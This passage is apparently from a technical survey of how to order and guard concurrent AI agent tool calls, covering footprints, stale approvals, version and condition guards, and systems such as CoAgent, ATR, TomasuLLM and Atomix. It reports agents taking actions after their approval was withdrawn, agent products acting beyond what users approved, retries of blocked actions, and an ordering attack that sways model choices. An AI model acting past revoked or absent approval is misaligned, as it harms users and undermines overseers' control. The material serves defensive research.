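Shell commands depend on many things that their text does not mention. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws, all since fixed, in which agent products took actions that the relevant approval did not cover. In five of them, something changed between the approval and the action. One product ran the approved command "sh ./script.sh" even if someone had rewritten the script since the approval. In another, a change to the list of places where the computer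 looks for programs made an approved command start a different program. A footprint based on the command's text would include neither the script's contents nor that list.

A call can also change more than its arguments name. Lyu and colleagues give the example of "kubectl apply", which sends Kubernetes a new description of what should be running. Kubernetes then makes changes until the cluster matches the description, and these can affect parts of the cluster not named in the command.

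Triggers, automatic actions that start when data changes, have a similar effect. The footprints for the contractor's account were based on the assumption that payroll keeps its own records. Suppose instead that deleting the account makes payroll send the final payment. Call 2 then also writes the payment, so it conflicts with calls 5 and 6, and the plan has seven conflicting pairs instead of five. A checker with the old footprints could let the payment go out before the agent adds the 200.

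Quotas connect calls that otherwise have nothing in common. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the agent €100 over budget. It cancels the hotel but cannot get a refund for the flight. The flight and hotel are separate, so the bookings' footprints overlap only if they include the remaining budget. Whether the order of the bookings matters depends on whether the booking tools enforce the limit. If they do, whichever booking comes first succeeds and the other fails. If nobody checks until afterwards, the agent overspends in either order.

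Clocks are harder to include because they change without any call writing to them. Suppose an agent plans to copy a large folder and claim a discount that ends at midnight. The calls share no data, but if the copy goes first, the agent may miss the deadline. To capture this, the checker would have to include the clock in the claim's footprint as something it reads, and count every slow call as writing to the clock.

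### Permission as something a call reads

An approval is also part of the state, because someone can withdraw it while an agent is working. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent prepares a new version of some software, and the owner then revokes the only approval to release it. The software and its destination have not changed, so a check of those two passes. If the footprint of the release includes the approval, the checker can detect the conflict, because the release reads the approval and the revocation writes it.

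Santos-Grueiro tested how often agents act after such a change. Five models each did a set of tasks under instructions that allowed an action only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval's owner withdrew it or altered one of those conditions. When nobody told the agents, they took the unauthorized action in 69% to 94% of runs, depending on the model. In some runs, the agent could not have found out. But even where another read would have revealed the problem, every model took the action in more than half of the cases.

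A notice greatly reduced unauthorized changes by most models, to one of 36 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Two smaller models still made them in 10 and 15 of 36 runs, although the one with 15 had usually sent the change before the notice could arrive. In a simpler test, the prompt stated outright that a required fact was no longer valid. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, went ahead in 207 of 215 such cases, while none of the others did so more than eight times. The stronger models' errors came mainly from missing information, which a checker could supply.

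Another of Santos-Grueiro's tests shows what different footprints would catch. Agents tried to update a support ticket after its approval had lapsed:

| What the system checked | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn just after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ticket's version | update went through | update went through |
| Ticket and approval, then the update as a separate step | stopped | update went through |
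| Ticket, plus a single-use permit issued by the approval service | stopped | stopped |

The results were the same in all 15 runs of each case. A checker that included permissions in its footprints would have flagged the withdrawal and the update as conflicting. Checking the ticket alone misses this conflict. But detecting the conflict is not enough if the approval can lapse between the check and the update. Searching the precedence graph for cycles would not be enough either, because the run may be serializable, as it was when a manager removed a client from the approved list.

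Including permissions in footprints would not have helped with the other 12 security flaws that Santos-Grueiro collected. Nothing changed in those cases, and the approval had never covered the action. For example, one product asked the user to approve a command while hiding some of its arguments.

### The model's context as shared state

The footprints described so far cover things outside the model. But every result also enters the agent's context, so in effect every tool call writes to the context and every later decision reads it.

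The order of results in the context can affect those decisions. Vashagh (2026), in *ChronosAttack*, gave models three tool results in a single prompt and asked them to choose one of three options. The results were identical each time, and only their order changed. The prompt told the models to consider all the evidence together and not to treat its position as a sign of importance. In a choice of cloud-backup provider, the new order changed how often the models picked one particular option:

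| Model | Original order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The effect was weaker in a second scenario, about shipping companies, where no model's share moved by more than 30 percentage points. With only two invented scenarios and ten runs for each order, the typical size of the effect is uncertain, but a swing from none of the runs to all of them is very unlikely to be chance. The calls that produce such results may only read data, so a footprint test would report that every pair of them commutes.

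If the checker includes the context in its footprints, every call writes to it, so all 15 pairs in the contractor's plan conflict. The checker would then warn about the order of the file copy and the payment. If the checker leaves the context out, it misses real dependences. For example, an agent might read a supplier's bank details in an email and then type them into a payment. The payment tool never opens the email, so the footprints of the two calls don't overlap, even though a correction to the email should change the payment.

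When the agent issues a batch of calls, their arguments are already fixed, so one call's result cannot change the other calls in the batch, and the checker can safely ignore the context when it compares them. The results can still influence what the agent does next. To keep timing from affecting the agent's next step, the software can wait for all the results and present them in a fixed order, as LangGraph's tool runner did in Khan's test.

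A fixed order makes the outcome independent of timing, but the agent's choice may still depend on which order the designer picked. Vashagh also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the cloud-backup results in all six possible orders. The model chose one provider in three of the orders and another in the other three, with the same even split in all ten trials.

For calls the agent hasn't written yet, the checker would have to know which earlier results the model will use. Khan tried to identify such uses after each step. Searching the agent's recent messages for the names of shared items found only 7% of the items the agent reported using. A second language model, which read the agent's output, found between 59% and 77%, depending on the model. The agent probably hadn't really used some of the items the second model missed. But any real use it misses leaves a gap in a footprint, and the checker is then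 no longer guaranteed to find every conflicting pair.

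## How many of the warnings are false alarms?

Two of the five warnings about the contractor's plan were false alarms. In one, the analysis flagged a conflict between copying the contractor's files into folder F (call 1) and removing the salary sheet from it (call 3), although the two calls normally involve different files.

The same problem arises while a plan runs, since a change can make the agent's information out of date without affecting its decision. Suppose the agent lists F, finds the salary sheet and prepares to remove it, while a colleague adds a photo to the folder. The agent's list is now out of date, but removing the sheet is still right. If the colleague had instead replaced the sheet with a harmless file of the same name, the list would also be out of date, and the removal would be a mistake.

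*Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures* (2026) compares definitions of conflict that differ on this point. Under the broadest, any two operations conflict if neither happened before the other. A narrower one also requires that they do not commute. The paper proposes that two operations conflict if one discards a premise the other relies on. The removal relies on the premise that the file with this name is the salary sheet, and the photo doesn't change that.

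### Three guards on the same write

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how well different checks tell harmful changes from harmless ones. Their test system, ShiftGuard, covers sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone a role. For each operation, it pairs changes that make the agent's planned action unsafe with changes that leave it safe, all occurring after the agent has read the state and before it writes.

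In one example, an agent wants to promote a snapshot, a saved copy of some data. This is safe only if the snapshot has passed validation, its data is intact, policy allows the promotion and nobody has promoted it already. All of this was true in version 17 of the snapshot's record, which the agent read. Three guards, which are checks built into the write itself, respond differently to later changes:

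| Change before the write | Global counter | Record's version | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails (version 18) | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| An audit field changes (version 18) | blocks | blocks | allows |
| Someone writes a note elsewhere (still version 17) | blocks | allows | allows |

The global counter goes up whenever anything in the system changes. The version guard checks only the record the agent read. The condition guard tests whether the promotion is still safe, regardless of version numbers.

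Zheng and colleagues ran the operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with a second program that made its change just before the guarded write. They also tried five hazards that the written safety conditions did not cover:

| Guard | Unsafe writes after 1,600 harmful changes | Share of 1,600 harmless changes blocked | Uncovered hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global counter | 0 | 100% | 2 of 5 |
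| Record's version | 0 | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| Safety condition | 0 | 0% | 5 of 5 |

Without a guard, all 1,600 harmful changes led to unsafe writes. Half of the global counter's blocks were false alarms, as were 44% of the version guard's (1,280 of 2,880). These shares depend on the design of the test. The version guard blocked 80% of harmless changes because that was the share that altered the record's version.

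In another test, sixteen programs kept changing records at random moments while agents took 0.3 seconds to think. The version guard wrongly blocked 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. At 70%, agents completed 77.8% of their actions safely with the condition guard, 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the global counter. The coarser guards therefore do worst in busy systems where most changes are harmless.

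The software has to check the condition as part of the write. When it checked the same condition in a separate step before writing, every harmful change that landed between the two steps got through. Changes made at random times rarely landed there, and at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe.

### The price of a precise guard

All five uncovered hazards got past the condition guard in every trial. In one, an agent granted a role after the approval for it had expired, and the written condition required an approval but did not mention an expiry date. The version guard and the global counter stopped this write because the expiry had changed the record. They also stopped two others, without any rule about what the changes meant. The remaining two hazards, a used-up quota and a new reference to a file the agent was about to delete, were changes to other tables, so none of the guards detected them.

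Zheng and colleagues also removed clauses from the conditions one at a time. Without the clause on permissions, the guard let through every write whose permission had lapsed. Without the clause on operational state, such as "the job has failed", it let through 81% of the writes that relied on an outdated status. Removing the clause on damaged data had no effect, because the clause against doing the same thing twice caught those cases too.

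Adding a missing clause to a guard may not be enough to make an operation safe. To fix the file deletion, Zheng and colleagues made the guard search the other table for references. This caught references that already existed, but the deletion still went wrong in all 100 trials where another program was adding a reference at the same moment. The deletion became safe only when both operations had to lock the file's record first.

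A version guard is unreliable if the model supplies the version number. Suppose the model has seen version 17 but writes 18 in its request. If validation then fails, the record moves to version 18, the numbers match, and the guard allows the promotion. With proposals from three small open models, the guard allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. Most came from Phi-4-mini, which gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals and had unsafe writes in 14.7% of its decisions. When the software recorded the version at the time of the read, the guard allowed no unsafe writes.

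### Rechecking only the reasons for an action

A condition guard tests one operation against fixed requirements. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that records the reasons for each action. The paper calls any change to something an agent has read a version conflict. The change is also a decision conflict if it undermines the agent's reasons for acting.

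Their example is an agent that proposes an £80 refund for a defective item and waits for approval. The agent may refund up to £100. Their system, ATR, gives one of four responses if something changes during the wait:

| Change during the wait | Response |
|---|---|
| The limit falls to £90 | Keep the refund, since 80 ≤ 90 |
| The customer's display name changes | Refresh the name and continue |
| The item turns out not to be defective | Replan |
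| The limit falls to £50 | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block |

A plain version check would treat all five the same way. ATR instead links each fact the agent read to the conditions that depend on it, and each condition to the pending action. When a fact changes, ATR uses these links to recheck only the affected conditions. The final write also includes the versions ATR checked, so the database can reject the write if something changes after the check.

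Lyu, Ren and colleagues tested ATR on refunds, repairs to cloud services, and purchasing. In 210,000 runs, 126,000 changes made the action invalid and 84,000 did not. With no check, the system released all 126,000 invalid actions. The version check released none of them but made the agent replan after all 84,000 harmless changes. ATR released no invalid actions and never made the agent replan after a harmless change. In a smaller test, it rechecked an average of 0.6 conditions per change, compared with six for a system that rechecked everything.

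The perfect score means less than it seems to, because the runs repeat only 15 different cases. The developers wrote both the conditions and the expected answers, and no language model took part. The test therefore shows that the software follows its rules, but getting the rules and links right is the hard part. When the researchers randomly removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the critical links, ATR released 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the unsafe actions. Each missing link allowed one unsafe action because no other check caught it.

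If a developer knows the conditions but isn't sure which facts each one depends on, ATR can link every input to the action. This avoids missing links but increases rechecking, and it cannot make up for a condition that nobody wrote.

### What cognitive serializability adds

A serializable run can include an action whose reasons no longer hold. For example, an agent shared a folder with a client just after a manager had removed that client from the approved list.

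He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, define a stricter standard called cognitive serializability. The database changes must still match some serial order. In addition, each committed action needs a moment s, once the system has locked or reserved its inputs, at which

current value of x = value of x that the agent saw, for every input x.

The inputs, which include documents, policies and approvals as well as data, must stay valid until the write is permanent. The shared folder fails this test because the approved list had changed. For a document, the system has to check both the text and whether the document is still in force, because a supplier's certificate can still match the copy the agent read after the issuer has withdrawn it.

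This standard rejects an action even if the changed input made no difference to it. For this reason, He and Yu define a weaker form, which allows the action if it is acceptable under the current inputs and the current policy. The system must test all the current values together, because two changes can each be harmless alone but harmful in combination. Suppose a company with commitments of 20 wants to place an order for 60, and the total must not exceed 100. If the commitments rise to 40, the total is 100 and the order is still allowed. If only the limit changes, falling to 80, the total is 80 and the order is also allowed. If both change, the total of 100 exceeds the limit of 80 and the order is rejected.

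He and Yu compared the two forms in a purchasing test with simulated agents. When inputs changed for 20% of actions, the strict form committed 80.1% of all actions and the weaker form 92.8%. By the weaker standard, about 64% of the strict form's rejections were false alarms. The true share may be lower, because the weaker form may have accepted some actions it should have rejected. He and Yu report correct results in all 28 of their scripted safety cases, but in one of them they count it as correct to accept an order of 60 with existing commitments of 45 and a limit of 80. The total is 105, so the order should have been rejected.

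### Whether a stale value changes the decision

All these tests use rules written by developers to define "harmless". Khan instead measured harmlessness directly. For each warning about a stale generation (a value that someone else changed between an agent's read and its write), Khan ran the agent's decision with both the stale value and the fresh one, keeping the rest of the agent's context fixed.

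| Agent's task | Warnings tested | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|
| Editor: write a definition | 100 | 0% |
| Engineer: resolve a support ticket | 33 | 54.5% |
| Triage: set a ticket's priority | 200 | 75% |
| Reviewer: assess a shared document | 43 | 100% |

The editor wrote its definition without using what it had read, but the reviewer's only task was to assess the shared text. The engineer could often reach the same answer from the ticket alone. In the triage test, the decision usually changed only if the old and new values fell on different sides of a priority boundary, much as the refund depends on whether the new limit is above or below £80.

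The detector raised 143 warnings about the editor and the reviewer, which worked on the same documents. Only the reviewer's 43 mattered, so 70% were false alarms. This rate is probably not typical, since Khan designed the workload to produce stale reads. In all the editor, engineer and reviewer cases, the agent read an item before anyone had written it, so it was missing a value rather than holding an old one. The triage test did compare old and new values, but it was an artificial task. Another language model judged whether the editor's and engineer's answers had really changed, and a person agreed with it on 59 of 60 answers.

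Khan suggests keeping the verified detector and adding an unverified estimate, based on the agent's role, of how likely each warning is to matter. The software would stop an agent only if the estimate passed a threshold. This would remove many false alarms, but an agent's role is only a rough guide to which warnings matter. For example, an editor asked to update an existing definition would depend on the old text, and a threshold based on Khan's editors would suppress the warnings that this editor needed.

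### Letting the agent judge its own warnings

When one agent changes something another has read, CoAgent adds a notice to the second agent's context. The second agent then judges whether the change is relevant, and either ignores the notice or repairs its work. In the canary case, agent B received a notice that the original service had a new image. B reread the image and corrected only that part of the canary. If the notice had been about a new line in a log file, B could have ignored it and lost no work.

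The agent has access to its reason for reading the file, which no general rule can capture. It can also recognize a danger that nobody wrote down. For example, a model might well stop if told that an approval has expired, even though the condition guard in ShiftGuard had no clause about expiry.

CoAgent's proof of serializability assumes that every agent correctly judges the notices it receives. In five of 100 trials with the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent received the notice but misjudged whether it was relevant. Stronger models will probably do better, as Lyu, Zhang and colleagues expect. Every workload in that test contained a conflict that mattered, so the 5% error rate does not measure how often a model would react needlessly to harmless changes. It is also too high for payments or deletions if nothing else checks the agent's judgement.

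A model that misunderstands its task is likely to misjudge a warning for the same reason it made the mistake the warning is meant to catch. Agent A had already dismissed the new canary as outside its task when there were no notices. Yang and colleagues object more generally that nobody can debug or audit coordination that happens inside a model's weights.

The content of the warning makes a large difference. Zheng and colleagues told four small models that a guard had blocked their action, in cases where no retry was safe:

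| What the agent learned | Tried the action again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, plus a possibly outdated copy of the state | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, plus the true current state | 26.6% |
| A required condition had failed, plus the true current state | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and the value that broke it | 1.6% |

Larger models would probably retry less often even with a vague notice, but a precise one adds little overhead. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a version guard for coding agents that gives precise notices. When it rejects a write, it returns the file's current contents, the changes since the agent last read the file, and a list of other files that have changed.

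In the retry test, a bad decision could do no harm because the guard would have blocked the action again. CoAgent has no such second check when an agent wrongly dismisses a notice. It delays irreversible calls, such as payments, until all agents earlier in its fixed order have finished. By then every relevant notice has been sent, but the agent may still have misread one.

Asking the model to rate its confidence does not solve this. In ShiftGuard, 87% of proposals had confidence in the highest of ten bands, and confidence separated safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as chance. The models could not see the later change, so they had no reason to be less confident when it was harmful.

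*StateWise* (2026) has the agent make a new plan from corrected information, while an independent check decides whether the action can run. This separation seems better for actions that are hard to reverse. An agent could still dismiss warnings itself when the work is easy to repair, such as a draft, because a wrong dismissal there does less harm than constant interruptions.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

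A limit proved by He and Yu applies to every guard, including a language model. Suppose two situations look identical to the guard, but the action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. If the guard ever allows the action in the first, it will also sometimes allow it in the second. The guard can rule out that mistake only by blocking the action in both.

There is a tradeoff between soundness and precision. A coarse guard that checks only version numbers cannot distinguish an audit note from a failed validation, so it has to block both. A guard that tests conditions can allow the audit note, but it is sound only for hazards that its conditions cover. Coarse guards are not fully sound either, because they miss changes outside the records they check.

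Developers can still choose what happens when their rules are incomplete. A condition guard allows any change that does not break a listed condition, so a forgotten condition lets a hazard through. A guard could instead block every change to the record except those on a list of harmless ones, such as audit notes. A forgotten entry would then cause only a false alarm. ATR is similarly cautious when it has no precise test for a changed input, and either makes the agent replan or blocks the action. In ShiftGuard, a guard that allowed only listed changes would have stopped the three uncovered hazards that changed the record itself and still allowed audit notes. To catch the used-up quota and the new file reference, it would also have to check the other tables.

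## What does it cost to check and enforce order?

False alarms create extra work as well as interruptions. For each pair of calls that a checker cannot show to commute, it may have to examine more orders, and each warning during a run can make an agent wait or repeat work. Checking mostly takes computer time, while enforcement also takes tokens, the small units of text that models read and write and that providers charge for.

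### Pairs, orders and classes

A plan with n calls has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and, if nothing restricts the sequence, n! orders:

| Calls | Pairs | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 720 |
| 10 | 45 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 190 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 3 × 10⁶⁴ |

A computer that tried a million orders per second would need about 77,000 years to try every order of 20 calls, but those calls form only 190 pairs, which is a manageable number to test. Comparing footprints takes almost no time. A checker that uses exact conditions can work them out once for each pair of tools, not for each pair of calls. CoAgent's ToolSmith built 25 tools, which form 325 pairs, counting each tool with itself. At 3.6 seconds per pair, the slower of Servois's two times for a simple set, working out the conditions for all 325 would take about 20 minutes. Real tools would probably take longer, but afterward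 the checker would only have to put each call's arguments into the conditions.

Sometimes a checker has to try different orders on a simulated copy of the system, for example to find a clash that appears only after a third call has changed the state. Partial-order reduction reduces the work by skipping orders that must give the same result. As de Colnet, Meel and Mathur (2026) explain in *Counting and Sampling Traces in Regular Languages*, two orders are equivalent if repeatedly swapping neighbouring independent actions turns one into the other. Each class of equivalent orders is called a *Mazurkiewicz trace*, and the checker needs to run only one order from each class.

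In the contractor's plan, an order's class depends only on which call comes first in each conflicting pair. If only the three hazardous pairs count as conflicts, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes of 90 orders each. If footprints treat each folder as a single item, the copy, the removal and the sharing all conflict with one another and can come in six orders. The copy and the deletion can come in two orders, as can the two payment calls, which gives 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 classes. The two extra conflicts, which are false alarms, therefore triple the number of runs. If the checker also counts the model's context as shared state, every pair conflicts and each of the 720 orders needs its own run.

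The reduction can also hide a hazard if the checker leaves out someone who might look at the data between steps. A checker that compares only final states might run just the harmless order, which removes the salary sheet before sharing the folder. If the checker includes the client's attempt to open the sheet, the three actions have six possible orders, which fall into four classes. One class contains only the order that leaks the sheet, so the checker has to run that order.

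When there are too many classes to run them all, a checker can test a random sample. But choosing orders at random favours large classes. In the contractor's plan with folder-level footprints, the classes contain between 15 and 45 orders, so random testing would reach some classes three times as often as others. De Colnet and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that samples classes almost evenly, and another that estimates how many there are. A developer could use the estimate to judge in advance whether a full check is feasible. The algorithms' running time still grows quickly if many kinds of action are independent of one another.

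Counting exactly is much harder. De Colnet and colleagues proved that it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. The difficulty arises when a rule, such as a limit on how often a program may switch between threads, permits some orders in a class but not others.

### Checking a recorded run

After a run, the checker has only one history to examine, but deciding whether it is serializable can still be hard. Papadimitriou proved that this is NP-complete when the log does not show the order in which writes to the same item took effect. Biswas and Enea, in *On the Complexity of Checking Transactional Consistency* (2019), showed that the number of participants matters more than the length of the history, because the checking time grows only polynomially with the length if that number is fixed.

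Biswas and Enea's search tracks only how far each participant has got. For three agents with 100 transactions each, that gives 101³, or about a million, possible combinations. For ten agents there are about 10²⁰, so the method works best for small teams. They also found that some weaker guarantees, including causal consistency, can always be checked in polynomial time, but that checking snapshot isolation, which many databases offer, is NP-complete.

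*Cobra*, a practical tool by Tan and colleagues (2020), reduces the search by first settling as many of the unknown write orders as it can. If one order would create a cycle with arrows already in the graph, the other must be right. An SMT solver then handles the remaining choices. Cobra could check about 2,000 transactions per second, far more than a typical team of agents would produce.

*Elle*, by Kingsbury and Alvaro (2020), avoids most of the search by choosing test data that reveals the order of writes. For example, it has clients append different numbers to a list. If a later read returns 4, 7, 2, the writes happened in that order, and the checker can draw the arrows and look for a cycle. Software that handles every tool call could get the same information for agents by numbering the versions of each item. It would then use the faster conflict test, which rejects some harmless runs.

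Many proofs that a problem has no algorithm faster than some limit relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, or on a stronger version of it. In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI refuted both with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Lower bounds that relied on either hypothesis no longer have that support. The NP-completeness results for checking histories still stand because they never depended on either hypothesis.

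### Locks, restarts and notices

Preventing a bad run slows agents down more than detecting one, because they may have to wait or redo work. The two classical methods of prevention are locking and optimistic control.

Under two-phase locking, an agent must lock an item before using it and keep the lock until its task is finished. Several agents can hold read locks on the same item, but a write lock excludes all other agents. Under optimistic concurrency control, agents work without waiting and keep their changes in private copies. When an agent finishes, the system checks whether another agent has changed anything it read, and if so, it starts again.

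Both methods are practical for databases because transactions usually take milliseconds. Lyu and colleagues point out that an agent may hold a lock through minutes of inference, and that a restart throws away minutes of paid work. Agents also tend to read widely at the start, for example by searching a whole code repository, so their reads often overlap with others' writes. Private copies are often unavailable too, because nobody can copy a live cluster for each agent and merge the results.

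CoAgent's protocol instead ranks the agents when they start and lets them all run at once. The final result has to match a run in which they took turns in that order:

1. When an agent reads an item, it receives the value it would have seen in its turn. CoAgent hides changes by lower-ranked agents, meaning those with later turns.
2. When an agent writes, the change takes effect at once. If a lower-ranked agent has already changed the item, CoAgent undoes that change, applies the new one and puts the later change back on top. It skips this if the later change would overwrite the item anyway.
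3. If the write affects something that a lower-ranked agent has read, CoAgent sends that agent a notice, and the agent repairs its own work if necessary.

Undoing a change requires preparation. Before a tool deletes a database, for instance, it saves the database's structure and all its rows, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards. CoAgent keeps this saved data until the agent's work is final.

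The fixed ranking prevents agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose x and y are both 8, one agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. If both act at once, x and y become 4. If each then receives notice of the other's change and corrects its own result, both become 2, then 1, and so on. If the agent that sets x ranks first, it sets x to 4 and ignores the other agent's changes. The other agent receives notice that x is now 4, sets y to 2 and stops.

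Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials of each pair. The last column gives the time for one of these pairs, the canary case:

| Method | Speed (one agent at a time = 1) | Tokens (one agent at a time = 1) | Problems | Canary case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 1 | | 50.2 s |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | about 1 | 87% of trials ended wrong | 31.8 s, wrong result |
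| Locking | 1.04 | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial | 53.1 s |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per trial | 63.7 s |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | 5% of trials ended wrong | 32.8 s |

Locking removed almost all the benefit of running two agents. Both took read locks on much of the system at the start, and then each needed to write something the other had locked. This caused a deadlock, which the system has to break by cancelling one agent's work. In the canary case, agent B lost its first attempt and spent about 21 seconds waiting.

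Optimistic control did worse. B had first read the whole group of services, so each of A's three repairs conflicted with that read. B had to discard about 32 seconds of work, although only the canary's image was wrong. With CoAgent, B corrected the image with one call and finished 6.4 seconds after A's change.

### Why another test found much lower costs

Khan also compared locking and optimistic control with no protection, but found much smaller costs. Optimistic control cost about the same as no protection in ordinary comparisons. A more sensitive comparison of matched runs found that it used about 8% more tokens on one workload, in which one agent plans and another executes. Locking added a clear cost only in the workload where three agents handle a support ticket, costing about 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

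In a further test, Khan raised the number of conflicts deliberately, with up to 16 agents writing to the same item. Over 155 matched sessions with GPT-4o mini, the cost of optimistic control followed a straight line:

extra tokens ≈ 0.1% + 108% × abort rate.

An abort cancels an operation because of a conflict. At an abort rate of 10%, the agents use about 11% more tokens than they would without protection, and at 90% they use almost twice as many. Each abort leads to roughly one repeated generation, and the number of extra tokens per abort does not rise as conflicts become more common.

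The main reason for the disagreement is how much work an abort destroys. In Khan's tests, an abort cancels one operation, in which an agent reads, generates an answer and writes. In CoAgent's tests, it cancels an agent's whole task, which may include dozens of tool calls. With smaller units, each abort destroys less work, but the check protects against fewer conflicts. If an agent lists some services in one operation and repairs them in the next, a check that covers only the second may miss a change made to the list between the two.

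The frequency of conflicts also differed. Lyu and colleagues built every pair of tasks to conflict. The 8% figure comes from runs in which Khan's software cancelled 5% of the writes at random, so it reflects the overhead of a chosen abort rate, not of real conflicts. The figures a company should expect depend on how often conflicts occur in deployment, which is unknown.

Some of Khan's overhead figures are also low because work was never finished. In the workload where one agent edits a document and another reviews it, both forms of protection discarded the reviewer's write in every session, which prevented stale results but lost the review. A system that had to deliver the review would need another attempt, which would add overhead.

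Token counts also leave out the time agents spend waiting. In Khan's high-conflict test, locking used about as many tokens as no protection, but its estimated running time grew several-fold with 16 agents. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, also found that waits grew under a single lock for the whole system, from an average of 0.56 seconds per task with 16 agents to 2.37 seconds with 64. With a lock on each whole workflow, agents waited even if they were handling different customers' orders. Their own system, Atomix, tracks each resource separately and avoided these waits. Good footprints therefore reduce delays as well as false alarms, because agents that share nothing never have to wait for one another.

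### Running ahead and committing in order

Information about order can also save time. A coding agent often waits while a test or a build runs, although its next few calls may not depend on the result. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this time to predict the agent's next calls and start them early. Computer processors have long used the same technique, executing instructions out of order but recording their results in the original order. The paper is named after Robert Tomasulo, who published an algorithm for out-of-order execution in 1967.

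A small model predicts the next call, and a second model predicts its result, so that the first can go on to predict the call after that. Each predicted call runs in a private copy of the workspace, while the system records every file that the call reads or looks for. When the agent reaches that point in its work, TomasuLLM accepts the early result only if four conditions hold:

- The agent has asked for exactly this call.
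- Nothing the call read has changed.
- The recorded output is intact and contains nothing random, such as a clock time.
- The call's changes can still be applied.

Otherwise, the system discards the copy and runs the call normally. In one example, the system checked a file's syntax early, and the agent then edited the file. The second condition failed, so the system ran the check again. Predicted results never count as evidence, because the system accepts only results from real executions.

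This approach avoids one of the hardest problems with footprints, which is declaring in advance what a shell command will read. The system instead records what the command reads in the private copy, before committing any changes. The tracing covers only local programs and files. TomasuLLM runs a call in the usual order if it depends on an outside service or has an irreversible effect.

Agents ran 1.31 times as fast on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. On 18 much longer tasks, they reached the same point 1.27 times as fast. If tools take up a fraction f of the running time, the speedup cannot exceed

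1 / (1 − f),

because the agent's own thinking takes as long as before. On the long tasks, the median share was 12%, which allows a speedup of at most 1.14. The best case spent 74% of its time in tools and ran about twice as fast.

Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 acceptance decisions and found no wrongly accepted result, which puts the error rate below 0.075% with 95% confidence. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that changed after a call had read it, and the system caught all of them. The agent still solved 41.7% of SWE-bench tasks.

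TomasuLLM used about 2.1 seconds of extra computing for each second it saved, partly because it accepted only 42% of its predictions. Processor time for the tools rose by 56%, and the prediction models needed almost as much graphics-processor time as the agent itself. Preparing a copy and checking the result takes one to three seconds even in simple cases, so running a very short call early is rarely worthwhile. The method suits a user who is waiting for one result more than a company that wants to run as many agents as possible.

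### Payments, emails and other final steps

TomasuLLM can discard a private copy, and CoAgent can restore a saved file, but neither can recall an email. Systems often handle actions that cannot be undone through compensation, a second action that makes up for the first, such as a refund. Compensation does not restore the earlier state. For example, a hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and other people may have acted on the booking before the agent cancelled it.

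Atomix therefore treats reversible and irreversible tool calls differently. An agent that books a trip might reserve a flight, a hotel and a car, then send a confirmation email. The reservations go through at once, because the agent can cancel them. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent only that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and deletes the unsent email.

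If other agents are working on the same bookings, Atomix also has to know when no earlier work can still interfere. It gives each group of calls a number, e, and keeps a marker for each resource. The marker reaches e only when all work on that resource with a lower number has finished. The group becomes final when

marker(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it read or changed.

Atomix sends the email only after that. If an earlier group has changed something that this group read, Atomix cancels this group instead. An agent that hangs can delay every agent behind it until the system stops waiting for it.

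Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, because a step had failed or the agent's information was out of date, for example:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Sending at once and compensating later | 400 |
| Restoring a saved point and repeating the work | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

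All the methods sent the 500 emails that should have gone out. Repeating work from a saved point sent some emails again, although it had done about as well as Atomix in a separate test of recovery from failed calls. Like Atomix with the correct label, two older methods let no unwanted email through, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of special code for the email tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row shows how much the label matters, because Atomix never holds an email if a developer marks sending it as reversible.

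*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the delay to an agent's whole task. It puts file changes in a temporary layer that only the agent can see, and messages in an outbox. Before anything becomes final, Cordon examines the task as a whole, including which results contributed to each message. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a password, summarize the log and prepare to post the summary in a team chat. Each step looks routine, but the combination could reveal the password. Cordon mainly looks for forbidden combinations like this one, not for wrong orders, but the outbox gives any checker time to act before a message is sent.

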